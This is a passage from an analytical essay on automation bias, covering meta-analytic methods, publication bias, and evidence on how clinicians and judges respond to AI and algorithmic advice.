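Paying people for accuracy has the most replications, but few employers could pay staff by the accuracy of each decision, because they would need to know the right answer. Explanations that make errors obvious have the best support for helping people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, but whether they work depends on the task as much as on the AI. Drawing a route through a maze makes it easy to check, but even a clear explanation doesn't make it easy to check a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend.

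Researchers could fill in the entries marked "unknown" with little extra effort by reporting how often people accepted right advice as well as wrong advice. Testing a remedy at realistic error rates would take more effort. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a trial needs 5,000 cases to observe 100 pieces of wrong advice. A remedy that lowers acceptance of right advice by one percentage point would lose 49 right answers over those cases, so it would have to prevent errors in 49 of the 100 cases where the AI was wrong to make up for them.

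## Meta-analyses and tests for publication bias

Most experiments on automation bias are too small to measure it precisely. Researchers can combine them in a meta-analysis, which calculates their average effect. The average is more precise than any single result, but it is useful only if the studies measure roughly the same thing, and accurate only if the published studies are a fair sample of all the studies researchers ran.

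### What an average of different studies means

The simplest meta-analysis assumes that every study estimates the same true effect, so that results differ only by chance. That is implausible when one team tests radiologists and another asks the public about films. Random-effects pooling assumes instead that the true effect varies from study to study. It gives each study a weight of

1 / (v + τ²)

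where v is the variance that chance adds to that study's result, and τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the true effects between studies. A large τ² makes the weights nearly equal. If τ² is 0.25, a study of 2,000 people gets only about 15% more weight than a study of 100, instead of 20 times as much. Small studies then have a lot of influence on the average, which is a drawback if publication bias affects them most.

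The statistic I² is the share of the variation in results that chance doesn't explain. It also rises with sample size, so a high I² doesn't always mean that effects vary widely, though people often read it that way. If a typical study has 400 participants, an I² of 96% means that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is a lot. With 40,000 participants per study, the same I² means a standard deviation of about 0.05, which hardly matters.

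The prediction interval is easier to interpret, because it is the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study should fall:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the average, and t is close to 2 when there are many studies. A confidence interval for the average leaves out the τ² term, so it can be narrow even when results vary widely between studies.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants on how consumers respond to AI. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans (−0.21, standard error 0.038, 95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14). But the between-study variance is 0.25, so the prediction interval is −0.21 ± 1.97 × √(0.25 + 0.038²), or −1.20 to 0.78. A new study could therefore find a strong dislike of AI or a strong preference for it. If the true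 effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour AI.

More than half of that variance lies between results from the same article, so differences between research teams can't explain most of it. Results varied with the comparison used. People responded less favourably to AI than to human experts (−0.27), but no differently to AI than to non-experts (0.01). Results also varied by date, averaging −0.42 for 2015–2019 and −0.12 for 2020–2025. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 results from over 119,000 people, also found a small and shrinking reluctance to accept AI. Only about 15% of the results that Zehnle and colleagues pooled used a behavioural outcome measure, so the pooled results are weak evidence of how often people follow an AI's advice, right or wrong.

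*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* comes closer to measuring reliance, though not specifically on AI. It pooled 346 results from 17,296 people and found that, on average, they moved their judgments 32% of the way towards advice from advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for descriptions that suggested high quality. The description was the only characteristic that independently predicted how far people moved. Giving more weight to advisers who seem better is sensible, but an average weight of advice doesn't show how people respond when the advice is wrong.

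### The 26% figure

The most cited pooled estimate of automation bias is that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The estimate comes from a systematic review by Kate Goddard, though Rosbach and colleagues (2026) credited it to Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review. The review's journal version, by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, covers 74 studies, but the 26% is based on only four of them (Goddard, 2012, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*).

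Three of the four, led by Hillson, Tsai and Southern, asked participants to read heart tracings with or without a computer's wrong interpretation. In the fourth, led by Sowan, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated or handwritten orders for children's drug infusions.

| Study | Wrong with the computer | Wrong without it | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson, 1995 | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 (1.02–1.51) | 43% |
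| Tsai, 2003 | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 (0.96–1.48) | 34% |
| Sowan, 2006 | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 (0.92–1.87) | 13% |
| Southern, 2009 | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 (1.05–2.37) | 10% |
| Pooled | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) | |

The 26% is a relative increase. In absolute terms, participants made about 12 more wrong decisions per 100. On the scale used earlier for clinicians, they lost about 19% of the answers they would have got right alone, with a 95% interval from 9% to 29%.

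A risk ratio from these studies doesn't transfer well to other tasks, because it depends on how often people err without help. In Hillson's study, which has the largest weight, 70% of unaided decisions were wrong, so the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.43 even if everyone with the wrong report had made the error. The risk ratio in Skitka's flight simulation could reach 14 only because unaided students missed so few events.

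Sowan's study is an odd inclusion because a computer-generated order is not advice about whether the order is correct. Without it, the other three studies still give a risk ratio of about 1.26.

The interval around the 26% is probably too narrow. Goddard's calculation treats decisions as independent, but Southern's 112 and 98 decisions came from 56 and 49 trainee doctors, each counted twice. If the full data set amounted to only half as many independent decisions, the interval would widen to about 1.05–1.51, which still only just excludes no effect.

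Goddard's I² of 0% is weak evidence that automation bias is much the same everywhere. She chose these studies for their quality and for having the most similar methods and outcomes, and four studies are too few to estimate how much effects vary. Even if we take τ² to be zero, the usual prediction interval uses a t-value of 4.3 with so few studies, and runs from about 0.95 to 1.7.

Results in the rest of Goddard's review vary far more. In a 1997 aviation study by Mosier's team, 55% of responses were omission errors and none were commission errors, whereas two of Skitka's studies found more commission errors. Some studies of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images reported no automation bias, although participants could have shown it.

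Four further studies recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a computer, and found that they changed right answers to wrong ones in 6% to 11% of cases. Goddard considers this the clearest measure of automation bias but could not pool the results, because none of the studies had a control group. The figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how often clinicians corrected wrong answers. In one study, clinicians went from a right diagnosis to a wrong one in 6% of cases and from wrong to right in 12%. In another, the share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though clinicians changed about a quarter of their initially right answers (7% of all cases) to wrong ones.

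No test for publication bias supports the 26% average. Goddard included a funnel plot but noted that there were too few studies to draw a conclusion from it. If four experiments of similar size had found no effect and gone unpublished, including them would reduce the average to about 12%.

### How tests for publication bias work

Suppose 100 teams study an effect whose true size is 0.20, each with about 100 participants, which gives a standard error of 0.20. By chance, about 17 of them will find a statistically significant benefit. If journals publish all of those and a quarter of the other 83, the 38 published studies will report an average effect of 0.30. A meta-analysis of those 38 will give a precise estimate that is 50% too high.

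A funnel plot graphs each study's effect against its standard error. Large studies should cluster near the average while small ones scatter evenly on both sides, forming an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one side of the funnel will have a gap. Judging this by eye is unreliable, especially with few studies.

Egger's test replaces the eye with a line:

effect = b₀ + b₁ × SE

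A slope, b₁, that differs significantly from zero means that smaller studies report systematically different effects. Publication bias is one possible cause, but the small studies may really have larger effects, for instance because they test clinicians in person while the large ones test people online. Hedges' g can also produce a nonzero slope when no studies are missing, because its formula gives larger effects larger standard errors. Egger's test often misses real bias when there are few studies, so statisticians usually advise against using it with fewer than ten.

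Trim-and-fill adjusts the average effect for studies presumed missing. It removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side of the funnel plot until the plot is symmetrical, then finds the new centre. It then puts the removed studies back, adds an invented mirror image of each, and recalculates the average with the invented studies included. This works if journals suppressed the most extreme results on one side, but it works badly if they suppressed results for not being significant or if true effects vary widely, because the method can then add studies that never existed or miss real ones.

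PET-PEESE uses Egger's line to estimate the effect in a perfectly precise study. PET, the precision-effect test, uses b₀, the predicted effect when the standard error is zero, as its estimate. If PET indicates an effect, researchers switch to PEESE, which replaces the standard error with its square because bias tends to be small among large studies and grow quickly among small ones. Both methods extrapolate beyond the largest existing study, and they can overcorrect badly when all the studies are small or when effects vary widely. They also treat every difference between large and small studies as bias.

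Selection models use the statistical significance of the results. In the example above, 17 of the 38 published studies, or 45%, are significant. If the true effect were 0.30, only about 32% should be. A selection model estimates the combination of true effect and publication probabilities that best fits such a pattern, and here it should estimate that non-significant results were less likely to be published. It needs many studies to do this well, and it depends on assumptions about how true effects vary and what editors and researchers select for. If a team tries several measures of reliance and reports the most striking one, the model may describe that choice poorly.

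### How much a correction can remove

In research on AI in education, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (Bartoš et al., 2026) reanalysed 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses, most of which had reported substantial benefits, and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. Correcting for this bias reduced the average effect to 0.196 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.323), about a third of the uncorrected figure. The prediction interval ran from −1.521 to 1.908, so the true effect in a new study could be a large harm or a large benefit.

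The same kind of correction can also leave a result nearly unchanged. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics learning, used software that fits both selection models and PET-PEESE and gives more weight to the models that fit better. The analysis lowered the probability of publication bias from an assumed 50% to 27% and estimated an average effect of 0.50. But the interval ran from 0.00 to 0.72, so this smaller set of studies is also compatible with the lower figure.

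These are studies of learning, so applying their correction directly to automation bias would be a mistake. But they show that many published meta-analyses can produce similar estimates that are three times too large.

### People with AI against people or AI alone

The largest meta-analyses of human–AI decisions measure how well people perform with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (positive augmentation) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (negative synergy).

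In October 2026 the same team published a successor that covers only generative AI, and its studies barely overlap with the earlier ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find the papers, decide which ones qualified and extract the numbers. A second AI checked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first screening and 83% after a full reading, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

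| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Experiments behind it | 106 | 451 |
| I² | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| Egger's test | Asymmetry (p = 0.002) | Asymmetry (p < 0.001) |
| Rough range for a new experiment | −0.5 to 1.7 | −1.2 to 2.2 |
| Synergy (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
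| Experiments behind it | 106 | 54 |
| I² | 97.7% | 93.8% |
| Egger's test | Not significant (p = 0.44) | Not significant (p = 0.10) |
| Rough range for a new experiment | −1.9 to 1.4 | −1.6 to 0.9 |

Neither paper's main results include a prediction interval, so the intervals in the table are estimates. If all the experiments have about equal weight, the standard deviation of their effects is roughly the standard error of the average times the square root of the number of experiments. For the figures in Zehnle's meta-analysis, this shortcut gives 0.50, the same as the published variance. The estimated intervals all extend well above and below zero, so the averages are a poor guide to the effect AI would have in any particular workplace.

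Only 54 of the experiments in *AutoAnalysis* also tested the AI alone, so its synergy result is less secure than one would expect from 420 papers. Excluding eight outliers among those 54 changes the average from −0.35 to −0.20. Still, two sets of studies with almost no overlap both gave negative averages.

The augmentation estimates are probably too high. In the 2024 analysis, the slope in Egger's test was 1.96, so a study with a standard error of 0.3 would report an effect about 0.4 larger than one with a standard error of 0.1. If the typical standard error was 0.15, the line would predict an effect of about 0.35 for a perfectly precise study, instead of 0.64. This is only an illustration, since it depends on the assumed standard error and treats the whole slope as bias. Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct their estimate because the available methods can overcorrect. For *AutoAnalysis*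 they tried trim-and-fill, which added no studies, but they acknowledge that this doesn't settle whether the estimate is biased. Four of the twelve reviews that supplied its first papers were about education, so some of the problems that Bartoš and colleagues found may affect the *AutoAnalysis* estimate as well.

### Why negative synergy is not overreliance

When the AI is the better of the two, negative synergy means that people overrode more of its right answers than they corrected wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer cannot pull the pair's score below the AI's, because the AI alone would have made the same mistake. Only overriding a right answer can do that, while correcting a wrong one can raise the score. Negative synergy in these cases therefore does not prove that people accept too many of the AI's mistakes.

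In the earlier example, the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%. Someone who ignores the AI scores 20 points below it, while someone who always follows it scores the same as the AI. Synergy is therefore higher for the person who always follows the AI, even though that person accepts all of its mistakes.

Accepting wrong advice can produce negative synergy when the person is better than the AI, but in the 2024 meta-analysis, combinations in those cases did better than either alone, with an average synergy of 0.46. The losses came when the AI was better, with an average of −0.54. In over 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, so the arithmetic applies to most of the data. The negative average is better evidence that people reject too much good advice than that they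 accept too much bad advice.

Vaccaro and colleagues explain this pattern by suggesting that people who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Ángel Cabrera's team in which participants had the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When identifying birds in pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI again 73%, but the two together only 69%.

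*Beyond AI advice* provides counts for ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. The AI disagreed with people and was right in 21% of all cases, and people adopted its answer in 34% of those. It disagreed and was wrong in 13% of cases, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those. Per 100 cases, people rejected about 14 correct AI answers and gave up fewer than three correct answers of their own. The analysis counts acceptance cautiously, which probably makes both acceptance rates somewhat low but is unlikely to explain this fivefold difference.

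The same analysis tested a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person decides whenever they disagree. Overall, this was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate, because the second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, often made the same mistake.

Positive synergy doesn't show that people resist wrong advice either. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) derives the conditions for synergy mathematically and applies them to seven clinical case studies. Synergy can occur despite automation bias as long as people and the AI tend to make different mistakes. With the bird pictures, if the errors were independent, the person would be right and the AI wrong on about 22 pictures in 100, and the AI would be right and the person wrong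 on about 14. Someone who followed the AI's wrong advice on 4 of the 22 and its correct advice on 13 of the 14 would still reach 90% accuracy.

### Whether publication bias would favour gains

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that if journals preferred certain results, they would prefer ones in which people and AI did well together. Publication bias is therefore unlikely to have produced the negative average synergy they found (−0.23). The asymmetry in the augmentation results supports this argument. If journals favored high scores by people working with AI, this would raise measured synergy as well as augmentation, since both calculations use those scores, and true synergy would be lower than −0.23.

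But striking failures are publishable too. The trial in which GPT-4 alone far outscored the physicians using it is at least as newsworthy as a modest success. Suppose true synergy is zero in every study, and journals publish all the significant gains and losses but only a quarter of the other results. The average will still be zero and the funnel will be symmetrical, so Egger's test will not detect the selection. But the published results will vary more than sampling error predicts, with an apparent I² of about 37% even though true synergy is the same in every study. If true synergy is slightly negative, the same selection will make it look more negative, just as selection turned 0.20 into 0.30 in the earlier example.

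Egger's test can't exclude this. In the 2024 analysis, the slope for synergy was −0.67, with a 95% interval from −2.39 to 1.04. That interval includes both zero and slopes steeper than the one that revealed the asymmetry in augmentation. The test in *AutoAnalysis* used only 54 experiments, all from peer-reviewed papers. This left out preprints, working papers and theses, where researchers might report disappointing results.

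A different kind of selection may matter more. Only about one experiment in eight in *AutoAnalysis* also tested the AI alone. Researchers may be more likely to run or report this test when the AI does impressively well. The synergy average would then come from unusually strong AIs, where adding a person lowers performance most. A funnel plot can't show this, because the other papers never made the comparison with the AI alone.

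The definition of synergy also introduces a small bias, because its baseline is the better of two measured averages, and the higher one tends to be too high by chance. If people and the AI are equally good and each average comes from about 50 observations, this raises the baseline by about 0.08 standard deviations. Measured synergy would then be slightly negative even if true synergy were zero. The bias is too small to explain −0.35, and it disappears when either people or the AI are clearly better.

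Publication bias would have the opposite effect on experiments designed to demonstrate automation bias. It would exaggerate the harm, because a team that gives people wrong advice has a more interesting paper if those people follow it. This is less worrying for older research. Goddard observes that evidence of automation bias there was usually incidental to a paper's main purpose, so it probably didn't decide whether the paper was published. But Goddard also notes that researchers rarely analysed or reported automation bias even when their data would have allowed it, and those who did may have been the ones who noticed something striking.

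### Explanations and simulated AI

The two meta-analyses by Vaccaro's team seem to disagree about explanations. In the 2024 meta-analysis, AI explanations made no significant difference to augmentation or synergy. In *AutoAnalysis*, augmentation was greater when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The team tested many characteristics without adjusting for the number of tests, but this result would still be significant after adjusting for up to 25 tests.

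The more serious problem is that the comparison is between experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AIs, easier tasks or different participants. The team describes these analyses as exploratory. A fairer test compares people who saw explanations with people who used the same AI without them. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled such comparisons, with 7,706 participants, and found that explanations improved performance only a little. Explanations look much more helpful when the comparison is with people who had no AI, but most of that benefit may come from the AI's advice. Haag also found that reported effect sizes were related to the studies' risk of bias.

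Even a real improvement in average performance wouldn't show that explanations reduce overreliance. Bansal's and Khanna's teams found that explanations make advice more persuasive whether it is right or wrong. This can raise average performance because the AI is usually right.

*AutoAnalysis* also omits much of the evidence on automation bias. Vaccaro's team excluded rule-based aids, simple predictive models and "Wizard-of-Oz" experiments, in which a person or a script stands in for the AI. These exclusions make sense for estimating how generative AI affects performance. But researchers who study automation bias often simulate the AI so that they can decide when it fails. The criteria rule out the mammography experiment, Cabitza's diagnostic simulations, the meal and maze experiments and nearly all the older work on alarms and cockpits.

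Most of the remaining experiments report one average over all cases, whether the AI was right or wrong. That average can rise while people miss more of the failures, as it did in Skitka's flight simulation.

### The missing estimate

No published meta-analysis gives a pooled estimate of automation bias corrected for publication bias. The 26% estimate from 2012 is uncorrected, and the large modern meta-analyses don't measure automation bias. When Sánchez reviewed the clinical evidence in October 2026, the clearest experimental estimate still came from a single study, the mammography experiment with 27 radiologists.

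Researchers could produce a better meta-analysis by pooling the share of correct answers that people lose when the aid is wrong. They would need experiments that compare people's aided answers with their own unaided answers, or with those of an unaided group, on cases where the aid failed. The experiments described so far and Goddard's four studies together provide only about a dozen such comparisons. That is barely enough for Egger's test, and the losses range from none to about four-fifths, so a selection model or PET-PEESE would give a very uncertain estimate. Preregistered experiments with public data would help more than a more sophisticated correction for publication bias, because anyone could then calculate the loss even if the original paper didn't report it.

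## Evidence from deployed systems, and how experiments differ from work

A better meta-analysis would show more precisely how people behave in experiments, but a hospital that buys software to mark possible cancers needs to know how its own radiologists will behave over thousands of scans, nearly all of them normal.

How much the difference between experiments and work matters depends on the experiment's purpose. An artificial task can show that people sometimes follow wrong advice despite good evidence against it. To predict how often they will do so at work, the experiment must also resemble the work in every factor that strongly affects the rate.

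| Feature | Common in experiments | Common at work | Laboratory figures are probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong advice | A fifth to a half | Often far lower | Too high per case, perhaps too low per error |
| Stakes | A few cents, or nothing | A patient's health, a defendant's liberty | Too high, unless following the system protects staff from blame |
| Feedback | None, or immediate | Late and partial | Wrong in an unknown direction |
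| Time | Set by the session | Set by the caseload | Wrong in an unknown direction |
| Expertise | Often none in the task | Years | Too high |
| Length of use | One sitting | Months or years | Wrong in an unknown direction |
| Other people | Usually none | Colleagues, supervisors, second readers | Perhaps too high |

Feedback at work can be late or missing. A radiologist who misses a cancer at screening may not hear about it for two years, and a judge who detains a defendant never learns what that person would have done if released. Goals also differ, because participants in experiments usually only have to give the right answer, whereas a judge also has to consider what punishment is fair.

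These differences push in several directions, so nobody can convert a laboratory figure into a workplace figure by reducing it by a standard amount. The best argument for some reduction is that workplace users are often experts. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, and Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report a similar pattern across studies of AI systems that explain their advice. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did their own kind of task. Three other studies of experts doing their own kind of task did find the bias, but it was much weaker than in studies of crowd workers or of experts doing unfamiliar tasks.

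This count of studies ignores how large the effects were. Its list of nine also includes one study twice, and its breakdown by type of participant adds up to ten. A more serious problem is that studies of experts tend to be small, because experts are hard to recruit, and so will more often miss a real effect. Expertise doesn't eliminate overreliance, since biased predictions misled the hospital clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues even on a familiar kind of task.

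### When the AI is rarely wrong

Suppose people are initially right on 60% of the cases that an AI gets wrong, and switch to its answer on half of those. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, it causes 300 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 90 new mistakes per 1,000 cases. If it is wrong 3% of the time, it causes 9. People may trust the better AI more and check it less, but even if they switched on 90% of those cases, it would cause only about 16 new mistakes.

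The AI's net effect depends on both these mistakes and the ones it corrects. The table's figures use two assumptions: people are also initially right on 60% of the cases the AI gets right, and anyone whose initial answer matches the AI's wrong answer keeps it.

| AI wrong | People switch to wrong advice | People accept corrections | New mistakes per 1,000 | Mistakes corrected per 1,000 | AI errors stopped by people |
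|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 90 | 140 | 90 of 300 |
| 3% | 50% | 50% | 9 | 194 | 9 of 30 |
| 3% | 90% | 50% | 16 | 194 | 2 of 30 |
| 3% | 90% | 90% | 16 | 349 | 2 of 30 |

The more accurate AI does much less harm, even to people who hardly question it. But the people in the last two rows stop only 2 of its 30 errors, so their review provides almost no protection. An experiment in which the AI is wrong 30% of the time could therefore exaggerate both the harm from wrong advice and how well human review protects against it.

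The large gains in the table depend on people making many mistakes that the AI can correct. Suppose instead that people start out right on 97% of the cases the AI gets right, accept half of its corrections, and switch to its answer 90% of the time when it is wrong. Per 1,000 cases, the AI then corrects about 15 mistakes and causes 16. Even an AI that is right 97% of the time may not help people who are already very good at the task.

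The 90% switch rate is only an illustration, but there is some evidence that people follow more accurate systems more readily. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites experiments in which reliance varied with a system's observed or stated accuracy. Skitka's students also made fewer errors when they thought their aid failed more often. Working conditions could make rare errors even harder to catch. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that screening radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue and heavy caseloads.

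None of this shows how much the switch rate rises when the error rate falls from 30% to 3%. To measure that, researchers would need to give different groups the same wrong advice and vary only the amount of correct advice around it.

### Cancer screening with AI

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to standard mammogram reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software sent the riskiest examinations to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The table adds two earlier results from the trial, which Sánchez reports.

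| | Standard reading | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | – | 44% lower |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did so. It didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

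MASAI is strong evidence that this way of organising screening works. It doesn't show how radiologists respond when the software is wrong, because the groups differed in the number of readers as well as AI use, and the results combine cases where the AI helped radiologists and cases where it misled them.

We can estimate how much automation bias these results could hide. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, an older version of a screening AI, apparently the one MASAI used, gave its top risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If the same was true in Sweden, about 0.65 of the 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women that standard reading finds would have had a lower score. In the British eye-tracking study, when the AI missed cancers that readers would otherwise have found, the readers missed 45% of them too. The same rate in MASAI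 would mean about 0.3 missed cancers per 1,000 women, while the AI group found 1.4 more per 1,000 than the control group. This estimate is rough because a score below the top isn't quite the same as a miss, but it suggests that MASAI's results are compatible with automation bias as severe as in the laboratory.

Some screening programmes keep the AI's opinion from the first readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The paper reports that this arrangement did better than conventional reading. The AI couldn't bias the first two readings, but the arrangement doesn't save the radiologists any reading time.

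A much larger trial could measure how radiologists handle the AI's misses. In November 2026 England launched a screening trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If half of them have AI-assisted readings and the rates above hold, roughly 225 cancers that radiologists would normally find will have a lower AI score. If the researchers record the AI's score for each woman, that is enough to estimate the share of these cancers that radiologists still find, to within about 7 percentage points.

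Studies of colonoscopy offer some evidence on the effects of months of use. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 685 patients in which software that highlights possible growths raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But after four Polish centres introduced such software, the detection rate in procedures done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That comparison covers 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors in the three months before and the three months after the change.

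The fall may mean that the doctors had come to depend on the software. It may also reflect a change in which patients had procedures without it, since patients were not assigned at random. If dependence is the cause, later comparisons between assisted and unassisted work will overstate the software's benefit, because part of the gap will come from doctors having become worse without it.

### Reminders and alerts

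Most decision support in hospitals is simpler than cancer detection. A message in the patient's record might recommend a vaccine or warn of an allergy. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 108 controlled studies of such systems, with 1.2 million patients. On average, the systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6).

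In the median control group, 39.4% of patients received that care anyway. On these figures, about one in ten of the patients who would otherwise have gone without it received it because of the systems. This may be an overestimate, because improvements were 3.7 points larger in trials with below-median numbers of patients than in the others, the kind of pattern that publication bias produces. Results also varied widely, with improvements of 10 to 62 points in a quarter of trials.

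Doctors evidently don't follow every computer recommendation. But the trials measured how often doctors followed generally sound recommendations, so they can't show how often doctors would reject a wrong one. Some refusals were probably sensible, since a guideline doesn't suit every patient.

Systems that made doctors record a reason for not following a recommendation achieved improvements 4.8 points larger than other systems, though the interval runs from 0.1 to 9.6. This matters for planning human oversight because the requirement is a simple way to increase the use of good advice, but it also makes wrong advice easier to accept than to reject. Kwan and colleagues had no data on wrong recommendations, so they could not weigh the two effects.

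Hospitals can easily count how often staff dismiss alerts, but this override rate means little unless we also know how often the alerts are right. Sánchez describes an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had been using to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Over 38,455 hospital stays, 88% of its alerts were false and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A clinician who judged every alert perfectly would have overridden 88% of them, the same rate as a clinician who dismissed 88% at random and so lost 88% of the true alerts.

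The sepsis model also shows that systems in use aren't always more accurate than the ones in experiments. Sánchez notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily judge how well a model performs overall. The test of the sepsis model compared its predictions with patients' outcomes and didn't examine what clinicians did, so it can't show whether they overlooked sepsis because no alert came.

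### Judges and risk scores

American courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges' use of these scores is hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Researchers have dealt with this problem in several ways, each suited to a different question.

The most direct way to test whether a tool's recommendation influences a judge is to randomize whether the judge sees it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a tool recommended either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge didn't see it and 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge did, a difference of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error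 of 2.0.

*Man and Machine*, a review of this field by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that judges in the trial followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Judges agreed with the tool equally often in cases where they never saw its recommendation, so its influence was much smaller than 70% suggests. They would have disagreed with the tool in about 30% of cases, and seeing the recommendation removed roughly a fifth of those disagreements, with a margin of error from about 6% to 32%.

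The recommendations did not change the judge's error rate. Following the tool every time would have raised it, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. The judge's reluctance to follow the tool was therefore reasonable in this case.

In another American city, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have at choosing which defendants to release. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated how many defendants would have offended or missed court if the algorithm had made the choice, releasing the same share as each judge did. They could do this because cases there are assigned to judges more or less at random. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than it would have been under the algorithm. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at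 random which recommendations to override.

According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the loss came from poor discrimination as well as too little reliance. The best 10% of judges beat the algorithm by using relevant information that it lacked. The others gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, and became harsher after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a violent felony.

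This is good evidence of underreliance, but it doesn't rule out automation bias in the same courtrooms. The method measures how much worse judges did overall by departing from the algorithm. Because every judge had the scores, it can't identify cases in which a judge accepted a wrong recommendation but would have decided correctly without it.

A third method compares people who are almost identical except for the recommendation. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied sentencing for non-violent felonies in Virginia, where defendants with scores below a cutoff received a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups posed nearly the same risk, so the recommendation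 must have changed the decisions. But fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one, and judges' use of the scores appeared to decline over the years.

Many of these refusals reflected judges' traditional leniency toward young defendants, who had high risk scores, rather than failed attempts to predict crime. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Accuracy figures therefore can't settle whether the judges relied on the tool too little, because that depends partly on what sentences are for.

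Recommendations can also affect judges by changing who gets the blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. For instance, a judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may face more criticism if that person commits a crime, so following the advice would be a rational response to incentives.

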